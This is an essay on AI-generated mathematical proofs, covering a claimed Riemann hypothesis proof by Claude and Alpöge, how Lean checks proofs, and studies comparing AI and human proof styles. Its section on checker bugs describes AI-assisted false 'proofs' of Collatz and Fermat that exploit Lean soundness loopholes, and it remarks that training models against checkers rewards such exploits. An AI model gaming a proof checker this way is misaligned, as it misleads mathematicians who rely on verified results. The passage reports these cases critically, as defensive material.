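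Stepanov needed an upper bound on the number of solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. One way to recognise a tenfold zero is to differentiate the polynomial repeatedly. The argument breaks down at this step for ordinary primes, because a whole number can't be differentiated.

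As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains it, Alpöge's statement describes replacing the missing calculus with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift acts like one more repeat of a zero. In the account that thezvi reprints, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for the primes up to X, or roughly 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. The square root also sets the size of the error that the hypothesis allows.

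Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz reports that the steps link primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and that a central idea is to build objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if we also know that it is smaller than a million, it must be zero. Rubinstein's account is 265 pages long and unfinished, so this description of the strategy may change.

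### What the human did

The timeline in Alpöge's statement starts on 6 October, with an OpenAI result involving a determinant named after Stepanov, and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge contributed the plan to combine two ideas and the setting in which to try it. Claude supplied much of the rest, including the length of the chain. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* quotes a footnote in which Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

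In August, Anthropic reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but had unintentionally produced a new partial result. Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the direction, Claude succeeded. But Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, and OpenAI had published its own result in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show how much the human steering mattered.

### Seventeen million lines

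The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November has 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, only one of which contains any comments. That is about seven times the size of Mathlib. A powerful rented computer took 21 hours to compile it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

His statement also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 68 years to read at ten pages a day. On 23 November Alpöge explained that the figure was a joke, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He had not wanted to attach a badly written machine draft to this problem, and thought he couldn't produce anything readable himself. At 50 lines a page, though, the Lean code alone would fill nearly 350,000 pages, which would take 95 years to read at the same pace.

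Volunteers who analysed the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. Nearly everything else builds tools for that argument, including established theories that were missing from Mathlib. They tried to shorten the proof by deleting whatever the main theorems never use, but this removed about 8% at most, and the trimmed version wouldn't compile.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives their lengths as 300,000 lines for the one meant to be readable and 76,000 for the compact one, about 230 times shorter than the original. Sernau explained part of the method in comments that ITHome reprints. In the original, each file used definitions from other files, so a person or model working on one file couldn't see that two distant steps did the same job. Sernau and Claude replaced each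 definition with what it stands for until they had one long, flat argument, simplified that, and then packed it up again. Some parts needed new mathematics. The original made a detour through material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a separate question in number theory, which the new versions avoid. Claude wrote all the code, with people giving directions and suggestions.

The compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, though it relies on Mathlib, which neither count includes. At 50 lines a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages. Two attempts to write out the argument in ordinary mathematical language ran to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Someone reading ten pages a day would finish the shorter one in less than four months. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent person has yet reviewed either in full.

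### How mathematicians received it

Checking took a day. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof, after running several independent proof checkers on the proof. James Maynard of Oxford had already told *The New York Times* that he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct, a level of certainty that the referees of the Kepler proof had needed years to reach.

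Mathematicians have been much less happy about what they can learn from the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which this proof "doesn't answer at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports both remarks and Maynard's view that the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it. Brian Conrad of Stanford, quoted by Off the Kuff, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

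*An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express reports that Terence Tao acknowledged the progress but said "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compared it to strip-mining. It may be too early to judge what can be learned, since nobody had yet had time to digest the argument. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof of OpenAI's weaker October theorem about the zeta function turned out to use many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Researchers needed several weeks to find that out, and Alpöge and Claude's proof is far longer.

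Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers described the situation in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician who has checked a paper line by line ordinarily ends up with a deep understanding of why the result is true. Here the computer, which is "way pickier than I am", has done the checking, and mathematicians have yet to gain that understanding. Anyone with a computer can download the Lean files and repeat the check, whereas Tymoczko's Martians had only Simon's word.

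The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether the proof could earn the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

### Did the length come from the theorem?

| Result | What people did | What the computer did | Original length | Acceptance | Later versions |
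|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, 1976 | Devised the patterns and rules, checked most of the unavoidability argument | Ruled out nearly 2,000 patterns | About 400 pages of microfiche and 1,200 hours of computing | Doubts until the new proof of the 1990s; formal proof in 2005 | 633 patterns |
| Robbins, 1996 | Reduced the problem to finding C + D = C | Found the proof | Fewer than 20 steps | Weeks | Easier to follow |
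| Kepler, 1998 | Reduced all packings to about 5,000 types of cluster | Ruled out the clusters | About 300 pages and 3 gigabytes | Formal proof after 16 years | Reorganised, but still needs large computations |
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | Wrote the rules for splitting the problem | Worked through about a million cases | 200 terabytes | Quick; verified checker by 2017 | No short proof known |
| Riemann, 2026 | Chose the strategy | Supplied key steps and formalized the proof | 17.4 million lines | One day for correctness | 76,000 lines after five days |

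Mathematicians accepted each of these results once they could repeat the mechanical part independently. This was easy for the Robbins problem and the Pythagorean triples, where every step was simple and explicit. The four-colour and Kepler proofs combined computer output with hundreds of pages of difficult prose, and referees had to judge both and how they fitted together. The formal proofs removed that difficulty by putting everything in one language, and Alpöge and Claude's proof was written that way from the start.

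A proof can be long because the theorem has no short proof, or because the search found a needlessly long one. Logicians know that some theorems with short statements have only enormous proofs, but nobody has shown this for any of the five in the table. The best evidence for which explanation applies comes from attempts to shorten the proof.

Mathematicians cut the number of patterns in the proof of the four-colour theorem by more than half in twenty years, but nobody has found a proof that a person could check unaided. So much of the length seems to come from the problem itself, or at least from Kempe's plan. The same is probably true of the Kepler conjecture. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of balls is best in eight dimensions in only 23 pages, but her method can't give the exact answer in three dimensions.

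Even when a case-by-case search is very long, the theorem behind it may have a proof that people can read. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a 13-gigabyte computer proof to settle the first hard case of a problem by Erdős about how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can be balanced. A year later Tao proved the general statement in an ordinary paper. The computer had found that balance first fails in its case at 1,161 terms, a number that Tao's proof doesn't give. Someone may likewise find a short proof that the Pythagorean colouring must eventually fail, without explaining why it first fails at 7,825.

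Most of the original length of the Riemann proof came from the search, since Anthropic's team removed over 99% of it in five days. The remaining proof may be closer to the length the theorem needs. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a 940-page draft proof on the same day as Alpöge. He wrote it without AI over almost twelve years, using a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If it holds up, a person and a machine will each have produced a proof of about a thousand pages.

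Even so, the compact version is unlikely to be the last. When Anthropic published it, a developer working alone with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, on a $100 subscription, had already covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines, although the remaining 30% may have been the hardest part.

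## What a machine-checked proof guarantees, and how acceptance is changing

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib needed only a day to certify Alpöge and Claude's proof because nobody has to read a formal proof to know whether it is correct. People have to trust a small checking program and a few axioms, and read the theorem's statement carefully. The rest of the code can be long and ugly without making the proof less reliable.

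### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof starts from definitions. As *Lean (proof assistant)* explains, a natural number in Lean is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 2 is the successor of the successor of zero. Two rules define addition: n + 0 is n, and n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. Lean works out 2 + 2 by using the second rule twice and the first rule once, which gives the successor of the successor of 2, or 4.

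The author then writes a statement, such as "0 + n = n for every n". Neither rule gives this directly, because both work on the number to the right of the plus sign. The claim holds for 0, since 0 + 0 is 0 by the first rule. If it holds for m, then by the second rule 0 plus the successor of m is the successor of 0 + m, which is the successor of m. So the claim holds for 0 and for the successor of any number it holds for, and therefore for every number.

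Lean stores a proof as a proof term, an expression made of functions. A proof that A implies B is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof that a statement holds for every number n is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. Lean checks the proof by checking that each function gets the kind of input it expects. Suppose a theorem turns any proof that a number is even into a proof that its square is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, it returns a proof that 36 is even. Lean rejects any expression that gives this theorem a proof that 7 is odd instead.

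Lean's kernel checks the finished proof term, however a tactic or AI model built it. According to Lean's documentation, a bug in a tactic therefore doesn't endanger the result.

Mathematicians normally allow three axioms on top of Lean's basic rules. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick a member from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as the same object, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4. Lean also accepts axioms that users add. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it, and fills in for the missing proofs with an added axiom that makes every statement true. Lean's built-in placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", also counts as an extra axiom.

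A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so gaps like these are easy to find. For stricter checks, Lean's reference manual recommends a program called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed-off environment, runs it through the kernel, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. This is sensible, because training a model to pass a checker rewards exploiting loopholes as much as finding real proofs.

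### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI help to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. The proof contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepted it. But it was invalid, because Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, had skipped a check on one part of certain elaborate definitions. Code that exploited this could prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

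Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Nobody could have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's normal front end catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. But Lean's release notes (2026) warn that comparator didn't protect against it.

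Running a proof through several independent kernels should protect against such bugs, but in this case it nearly failed. The checker nanoda, written in a different programming language, inspected the part that Lean's own kernel had skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought this was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, which *Lean4Lean* (2024) had introduced as a safeguard against kernel errors, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that kernel's treatment of these definitions.

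The security company Trail of Bits found a different loophole and describes it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For extremely distant positions, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, while its compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text is not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The trick works only if the proof relies on compiled code, and the proof's list of axioms then has four entries instead of three.

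These episodes suggest that a careful reader should check the axioms and use more than one up-to-date kernel. They also show an advantage over human referees, whose past judgments can't be rerun. When developers fix a kernel, anyone can run every old proof through it again to see whether any depended on the bug.

### Proving the wrong thing

The kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. For example, 2 − 3 = 0 in Lean when the numbers are natural numbers. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. This convention is convenient for programmers and harmless to anyone who remembers it.

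Suppose someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They write that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which (p − q)² is at most 4. On paper this is correct, since squaring removes the sign and the only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3. But in Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0, so if p is 2 and q is any larger prime, (p − q)² is 0. There are infinitely many such q by Euclid's theorem, so a student could prove in a few lines what looks like a famous open problem, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. Declaring p and q to be integers fixes the statement.

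A formal statement can also fail by assuming something impossible. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no such primes exist. In a statement with twenty technical assumptions, it can be hard to notice that no object satisfies all of them.

Only the definitions that the final statement uses can cause this trouble. A bad definition used only inside the proof may make the proof harder to complete, but it cannot make the conclusion false. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only positive whole numbers, addition and powers, so a schoolchild could check the statement even if the proof runs to millions of lines. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Van Doorn needed definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any of them would change the theorem.

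Some authors already divide the work this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author chose the questions, read the main text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Some results from earlier papers appear in the code as assumptions, so the kernel confirms only that the conclusions hold if those results are right.

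The same goes for *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026), which assumes the unproved *abc* conjecture. Its authors gave the AI system AxiomProver the statements in ordinary mathematical language, and the system formalized and proved them. The formal statement and the proof are in separate files, so a reader can find out what the AI proved by reading only the first.

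### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Formalizing a major theorem used to take years, as it did for the Kepler conjecture. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began to formalize Maryna Viazovska's proof about packing balls in eight dimensions. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes how a growing team worked on it for almost two years. Then Math Inc., a company that had been contributing openly, stopped communicating and finished the formalization with its AI agent Gauss. The company then formalized the 24-dimensional version without further input from the team.

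Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The plan for the first phase was 86 pages long. On 7 August 2026, a small team at Anthropic started dozens of Claude agents on the same theorem, and the agents finished on 17 August. Anthropic published the result in September. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents averaged nearly two theorems a minute.

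Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, and collaborators. It keeps a map of all the statements and how they depend on each other. Many agents could work at once because each could take any unproved statement and prove it assuming the statements it depended on. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities.

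The agents also reviewed one another's statements, since trying to prove a false one wastes time. On the last day, an agent approved a lemma that was false as written. Another agent found the counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

When each statement is proved by assuming others, the reasoning can become circular. If A relies on B and B relies on A, both can pass their own checks though neither has been proved. The whole proof was therefore recompiled away from the platform, which confirmed that it had no circular dependencies. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

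Buzzard compiled the code himself. In *FLT*, a post on the Xena Project's blog, he congratulated Anthropic on completing a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems that people had been working through with various proof checkers. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That is fair, because Wiles had proved the theorem three decades earlier and Claude followed a 1995 account of his argument. But we can learn a lot from the exercise about the time and money that checking takes. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers using three ordinary Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

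### The classification in twenty-four

A group is a set of symmetries that can be combined and undone. Finite simple groups are the finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller ones, much as primes can't be factored. Under the classification, each one belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Scientific American puts the full proof at about 15,000 pages, though some say closer to 10,000, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

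Hardly anyone has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Mathematicians generally regarded the theorem as proved in the early 1980s, but the proof of one long case was incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith finished it in 2004. *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker's history of the project, includes the roles of trust and consensus among its main themes.

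In 2024, a contributor to Lean's discussion forum thought it hopeless to get people to formalize a proof as long as that of the classification of finite simple groups (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). They suggested it as a standard challenge for AI, because its arguments need less elaborate machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem. Two years later, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalized the proof in 24 days, equivalent to more than 600 pages of published argument a day.

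The agents found errors in the published proofs, most of them minor. The theorem held, but some of the arguments that specialists had trusted were wrong. The Kepler formalization had the same outcome. These are only two examples, and both theorems had attracted unusual scrutiny, so we don't know how an ordinary paper with two referees would fare. It has only now become practical to find out on a large scale.

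### What institutions ask for

OpenAI's October release shows that machine checking is still used unevenly. The Xena Project's post *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with checkable code. People have to read the other 400 or so to know whether they are right. The sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches at once.

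Human checking is slow even when the result is famous. In 1993 several mathematicians spent two months going through Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed about another year to repair it. Meanwhile the number of papers is rising quickly. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 47,127 mathematics listings in the first eight months of 2026 on arXiv, the site where mathematicians post papers before publication. That was 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025, though the count includes papers that belong mainly to other subjects. The share of authors who posted at least five papers in the period rose from 2.45% to 3.80%.

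arXiv moderates papers but does not referee them. In 2023 it told authors that they were responsible for everything in a paper, including anything an AI tool had written, and should not list such a tool as an author. Journals still depend on referees, and a formal proof can relieve them of checking the steps, but not of judging whether the paper is worth publishing.

A formal proof does not replace any of the Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions, including the two-year wait. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that within a week of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, the institute said it was considering announcing that the problem had "apparently been settled".

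Mathematical societies have so far concentrated on conduct. In June 2026 an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. According to noze, the declaration lists unreliable results among five risks, and its signatories include Tao and Buzzard. It grew out of a 2025 workshop. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), the workshop's organisers recommended a non-binding statement of principles, which might cover citation, the licensing of formal libraries, and disclosure of computing and training data. They left open how formal proofs should fit into the publication system.

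Mathlib has a separate standard. Its maintainers want general, tidy code that others can build on, and Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat proof is not yet in a form they would accept.

### Is a checked proof enough?

Many mathematicians would agree that a formal proof settles whether a theorem is true, provided the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem. Buzzard, for example, accepted that Claude's code proves Fermat's Last Theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. The dispute is over whether accepting a theorem should mean more than accepting that it is true.

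Avigad, who directs an institute that promotes these tools, called the sphere-packing formalization "close to worthless" on its own. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and feared that a company's announcement would remove any incentive to tidy up the code. This argument is strong for theorems that people have already checked, but much weaker for a new one like the Riemann hypothesis, where the formal proof gave mathematicians a certainty they could not have had otherwise.

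Gamburd's objection does apply to new theorems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with 616,000 lines of Lean and a 166-page text that, when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly said they had read in full. By contrast, Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's related work to Tao in half an hour on the phone. Gamburd borrows Henri Poincaré's distinction between knowing that no obstacle blocks a route and knowing why someone chose it. A formal proof gives only the first kind of knowledge.

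In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson add that a proof doesn't need to be correct to be valuable. Kempe's flawed 1879 argument about map colouring is a good example. A proof checker would have rejected it, but mathematicians would still have wanted the idea in it. This supports publishing promising failed arguments, but it gives no reason to call them proofs.

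Commelin and colleagues worry that if journals come to expect formal proofs, mathematicians may drift towards questions that are easy to formalize, a less direct effect they sum up as "means reshape ends". Mathematicians in a field whose basic objects are already in Mathlib have a head start, while those in other fields must first write and agree on definitions. Even stating results formally can require specialists. According to Xena's *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time*, a team of postdocs with a dedicated grant put together Lean statements of 50 recent theorems from *Annals*.

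AI reduces this bias but does not remove it. Claude's agents built the theory they needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody had to read most of it because the theorem's statement doesn't mention it. In fields where theorems are about newly defined objects, specialists would still have to check those definitions one by one.

Different rules of acceptance would let in quite different theorems:

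| Rule | Would let in | Would keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Only a formal proof of a faithful statement counts | The Riemann hypothesis; OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result; the classification since October 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem from 1995 to 2026; more than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts; most published mathematics |
| Specialists have read the proof and vouch for it | Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995; the classification in the 1980s, gap included; Kempe's false proof for 11 years | The Kepler conjecture as first submitted; the Riemann hypothesis as first released |
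| A formal proof and an explanation that specialists have followed | The unit distance counterexample; the Kepler conjecture since 2014 | The Riemann hypothesis, for now |
| The Clay Institute's rules | The Poincaré conjecture | The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes until at least 2028 |
| Mathlib's standards | General results in reusable code | Claude's Fermat proof as it stands |

Requiring a formal proof for everything would be absurd today because it would exclude most of the literature. Relying only on readers would leave the Riemann hypothesis officially open even though the evidence for it is better than for most published theorems. It seems better to judge truth and understanding separately, much as Lean's manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. A theorem could count as true once its formal proof passes the checker and specialists confirm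 that the formal statement is the intended one, and as understood only when someone can explain it.

Anthropic did something like this in August, when Claude raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic released a formal proof, but two of its mathematicians also studied the paper and wrote a short note for experts, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it.

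Readers are also needed to establish whether a proof is new, because Lean checks only whether its steps are valid. The blogger mvidmar notes that OpenAI's ten August proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and that two mathematicians nevertheless recognised their own arguments in them.

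## Measured differences between AI and human proofs

Mathematicians who complain that AI proofs are long-winded or hard to follow usually have a particular paper in mind. To test whether the complaint holds more widely, researchers have compared human and machine proofs of the same statements, mostly in 2026. People expected a difference long before there was much to measure. At the 2015 panel that Freiberger and Thomas described, the computer scientist Andrew Pitts called the proofs that programs produce to verify software "large and ugly".

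### Euclid, proved again

Euclid's *Elements* suits a comparison of AI and human proofs because each proposition rests only on what comes before it. The book proves 465 propositions about geometry and whole numbers, starting from 132 definitions, five postulates (for example, that we can draw a straight line between any two points) and five "common notions" (for example, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other). *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) reports on three AI models proving all 465 propositions again.

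A separate agent worked on each proposition. It received the statement and a list of what it could cite, including every earlier proposition, but did not receive Euclid's proof or any other agent's work. It returned a proof and a list of everything the proof used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For the human proofs, Li and colleagues used Thomas Heath's English translation, which records the citations in each proof.

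They compared the lists with the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists together. Suppose Heath's proof cites three theorems, and an AI proof cites two of those and two definitions. The lists share two of five distinct items, so their similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. On average, two Opus runs scored about 0.68 against each other, and an Opus run scored about 0.37 against Heath.

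The AI proofs relied much more on Euclid's starting points. Definitions, postulates and common notions made up 13% of Heath's citations, about 40% of Opus's and 47% of GPT-6 Astra's. When the models cited theorems, they tended to choose ones from earlier in the book. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up".

The two lists have nothing in common for Proposition 18 of Book V. In modern notation, the proposition states that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. Euclid argues by contradiction. If the second equation fails, then (a + b) : b equals the ratio of c + d to some length other than d, and three earlier theorems show that this is impossible.

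The AI instead went back to Euclid's definition of equal ratios. Two ratios a : b and c : d are equal if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb in the same way (greater, equal or less) as mc compares with nd. A direct proof can then compare m(a + b) with nb. If m is at least n, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, and m(c + d) is likewise greater than nd. Otherwise, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma and (n − m)b. Since the ratios are equal, these compare in the same way as mc and (n − m)d, and adding md to both gives m(c + d) and nd, as required.

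This direct proof is arguably better than Euclid's because it doesn't need his assumption that a length with the right ratio to c + d always exists. Later commentators criticised Euclid for not proving that assumption.

### Same argument, longer list

A low similarity score doesn't always mean the arguments differ. Li and colleagues also had an AI judge sort the proofs by type. Across the three Opus runs, about 5% of the proofs had exactly Heath's citations, 68% followed Heath's argument in more or less detail, and 27% took a different route. GPT-6 Astra took a different route in 35% of its proofs, and Fable in 7%. So all three models usually rediscovered, or remembered, Euclid's argument.

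Opus took different routes more often on harder propositions. The share rose from 10% where Heath's proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern. Fable did not, but it took only 34 different routes in total, too few to show a trend. Longer proofs probably offer more places to take a different route. But the share also rose with the number of earlier results available, which mostly measures how late a proposition comes in the book. The models may remember the early propositions better, since geometry students meet those first.

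The models have almost certainly seen Euclid's proofs in training, since the text is freely available. That would tend to make their proofs more like Heath's, so proofs by models that had never read Euclid might differ more from his.

Other features of the experiment probably exaggerate the difference. Opus made about 3,575 citations per run, against Heath's 1,889, so even if each AI list had included everything in Heath's, the similarity would have averaged only a little over a half. Li and colleagues had told the agents to record everything they used, while Heath left many obvious definitions and common notions unstated, as modern authors do. Some of the gap between 13% and 40% therefore comes from differences in how much was written down.

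The figure of 0.68 also comes from comparing one model with itself. Li and colleagues report that different models agree with each other more than they agree with Heath, which is better evidence of a shared style. But they compared the models with only one human text. Two human authors working separately might agree no better than 0.37, so without a second human text we can't tell how much of the difference comes from comparing a person with a machine.

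Two of the researchers, both with mathematical training, checked all 29 proofs that the AI judge had marked as wrong and overturned three of those verdicts. Those three proofs established exactly what the proposition states, about square numbers, while Heath's proof also covers cubes. The researchers also checked a random sample of 18 of the 371 proofs that the judge had classified as taking a different route from Heath's. They agreed with all 18 classifications, though they found four borderline. Finding no errors in a sample of 18 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. They did not sample the larger group that the judge had classified as following Heath's argument, so it may contain some different routes that the judge missed.

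The AI proofs were longer too. Heath's proofs average 314 words, GPT-6 Astra's 375, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702. Opus wrote about 74 words per citation and Heath about 77, so Opus's proofs are longer roughly in proportion to their extra citations. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 35 words per citation.

### Equations where people draw lines

In an earlier study, *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 4,895 modern competition problems, each with one human and one AI solution, and labelled the solutions with strategies from a list of 30. The human solutions more often used symmetry, extra lines drawn in a figure, or quantities that stay the same throughout a process. The AI solutions relied more on algebra, equations and coordinates. The strategies differed most in geometry and were much the same in algebra and number theory.

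We can see the difference in two proofs that if AB is a diameter of a circle and P is another point on the circle, then angle APB is a right angle. A person might draw the line from the centre to P, which splits triangle ABP into two isosceles triangles. If the equal angles are x in one and y in the other, the angles of ABP are x, y and x + y. These add up to 180 degrees, so x + y is 90. With coordinates, we can put A at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0) and P at (s, t), where s² + t² = 1. The lines from P to A and B are perpendicular if (s + 1)(s − 1) + t² = 0, which is true because the left side equals s² + t² − 1.

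The second proof needs no insight into the figure, and its method works on many other geometry problems. The first needs someone to think of the extra line, but it makes it easier to see where the right angle comes from.

Liang and colleagues then gave two small models single strategies as hints. Hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when they came from human solutions, while hints about splitting a problem into cases or setting up coordinates worked better when they came from AI solutions, particularly in geometry. So a model may favour coordinates partly because it can carry out such plans reliably. Both models were much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, which may not have the same limitation.

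*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) found a more moderate difference on 382 competition problems. The researchers collected human solutions from the web and used an AI model to group the human and AI solutions by technique. On average, 24% of the correct AI solutions used a technique that appeared in none of the human ones, and 31% of the human solutions had no AI counterpart. In geometry, 47% of GPT-5.4's correct solutions had no human counterpart. In number theory, models often used obscure results from the literature. Petrov and colleagues warn that their collection of human solutions is incomplete, so the techniques missing from it may not be new.

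### Padding and repetition

Several studies have described AI proofs as wordy. One, by Chen and Wang and cited by Li and colleagues, found that DeepSeek-R1 returned repeatedly to local details. Word counts alone can't show whether the extra words are needed, so Petrov and colleagues asked a strong AI model to shorten each proof as far as it could without changing the logic, then divided the old length by the new one. A proof that shrinks from 700 words to 200 scores 3.5, which was the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often restated the goal, spelled out each step at length, and repeated the result before giving the answer.

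Proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had much less to cut. When Petrov and colleagues compared correct solutions to the same problem, DeepSeek's was more concise than Gemini's nearly every time. Some models pad their proofs a lot and others hardly at all, so padding isn't a general feature of AI proofs. The study applied the test only to AI solutions, so it doesn't show how much padding human solutions have.

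Formal proofs can be measured more exactly because a program can count their steps. In Lean, an author can prove an intermediate claim, name it and use it later. If a 20-step argument is needed three times, writing it out each time takes 60 steps, while proving it once takes 20 plus a few for naming and reusing it. If the argument is needed only once, naming it makes the proof slightly longer.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's October release with the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs in OpenAI's code longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also repeated arguments that could have been proved once. They achieved 31% of the saving available from naming repeated arguments, compared with 73% in Mathlib.

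Some of this comes from tools, because a tactic that does routine arithmetic can write out the same steps over and over, and no author can tidy up its output. When Aryal repeated the measurement on proofs without such automation, the figures became 55% and 86%. OpenAI's proofs had at first looked longer than Mathlib's, but the same check showed that most of the extra length came from using more automation.

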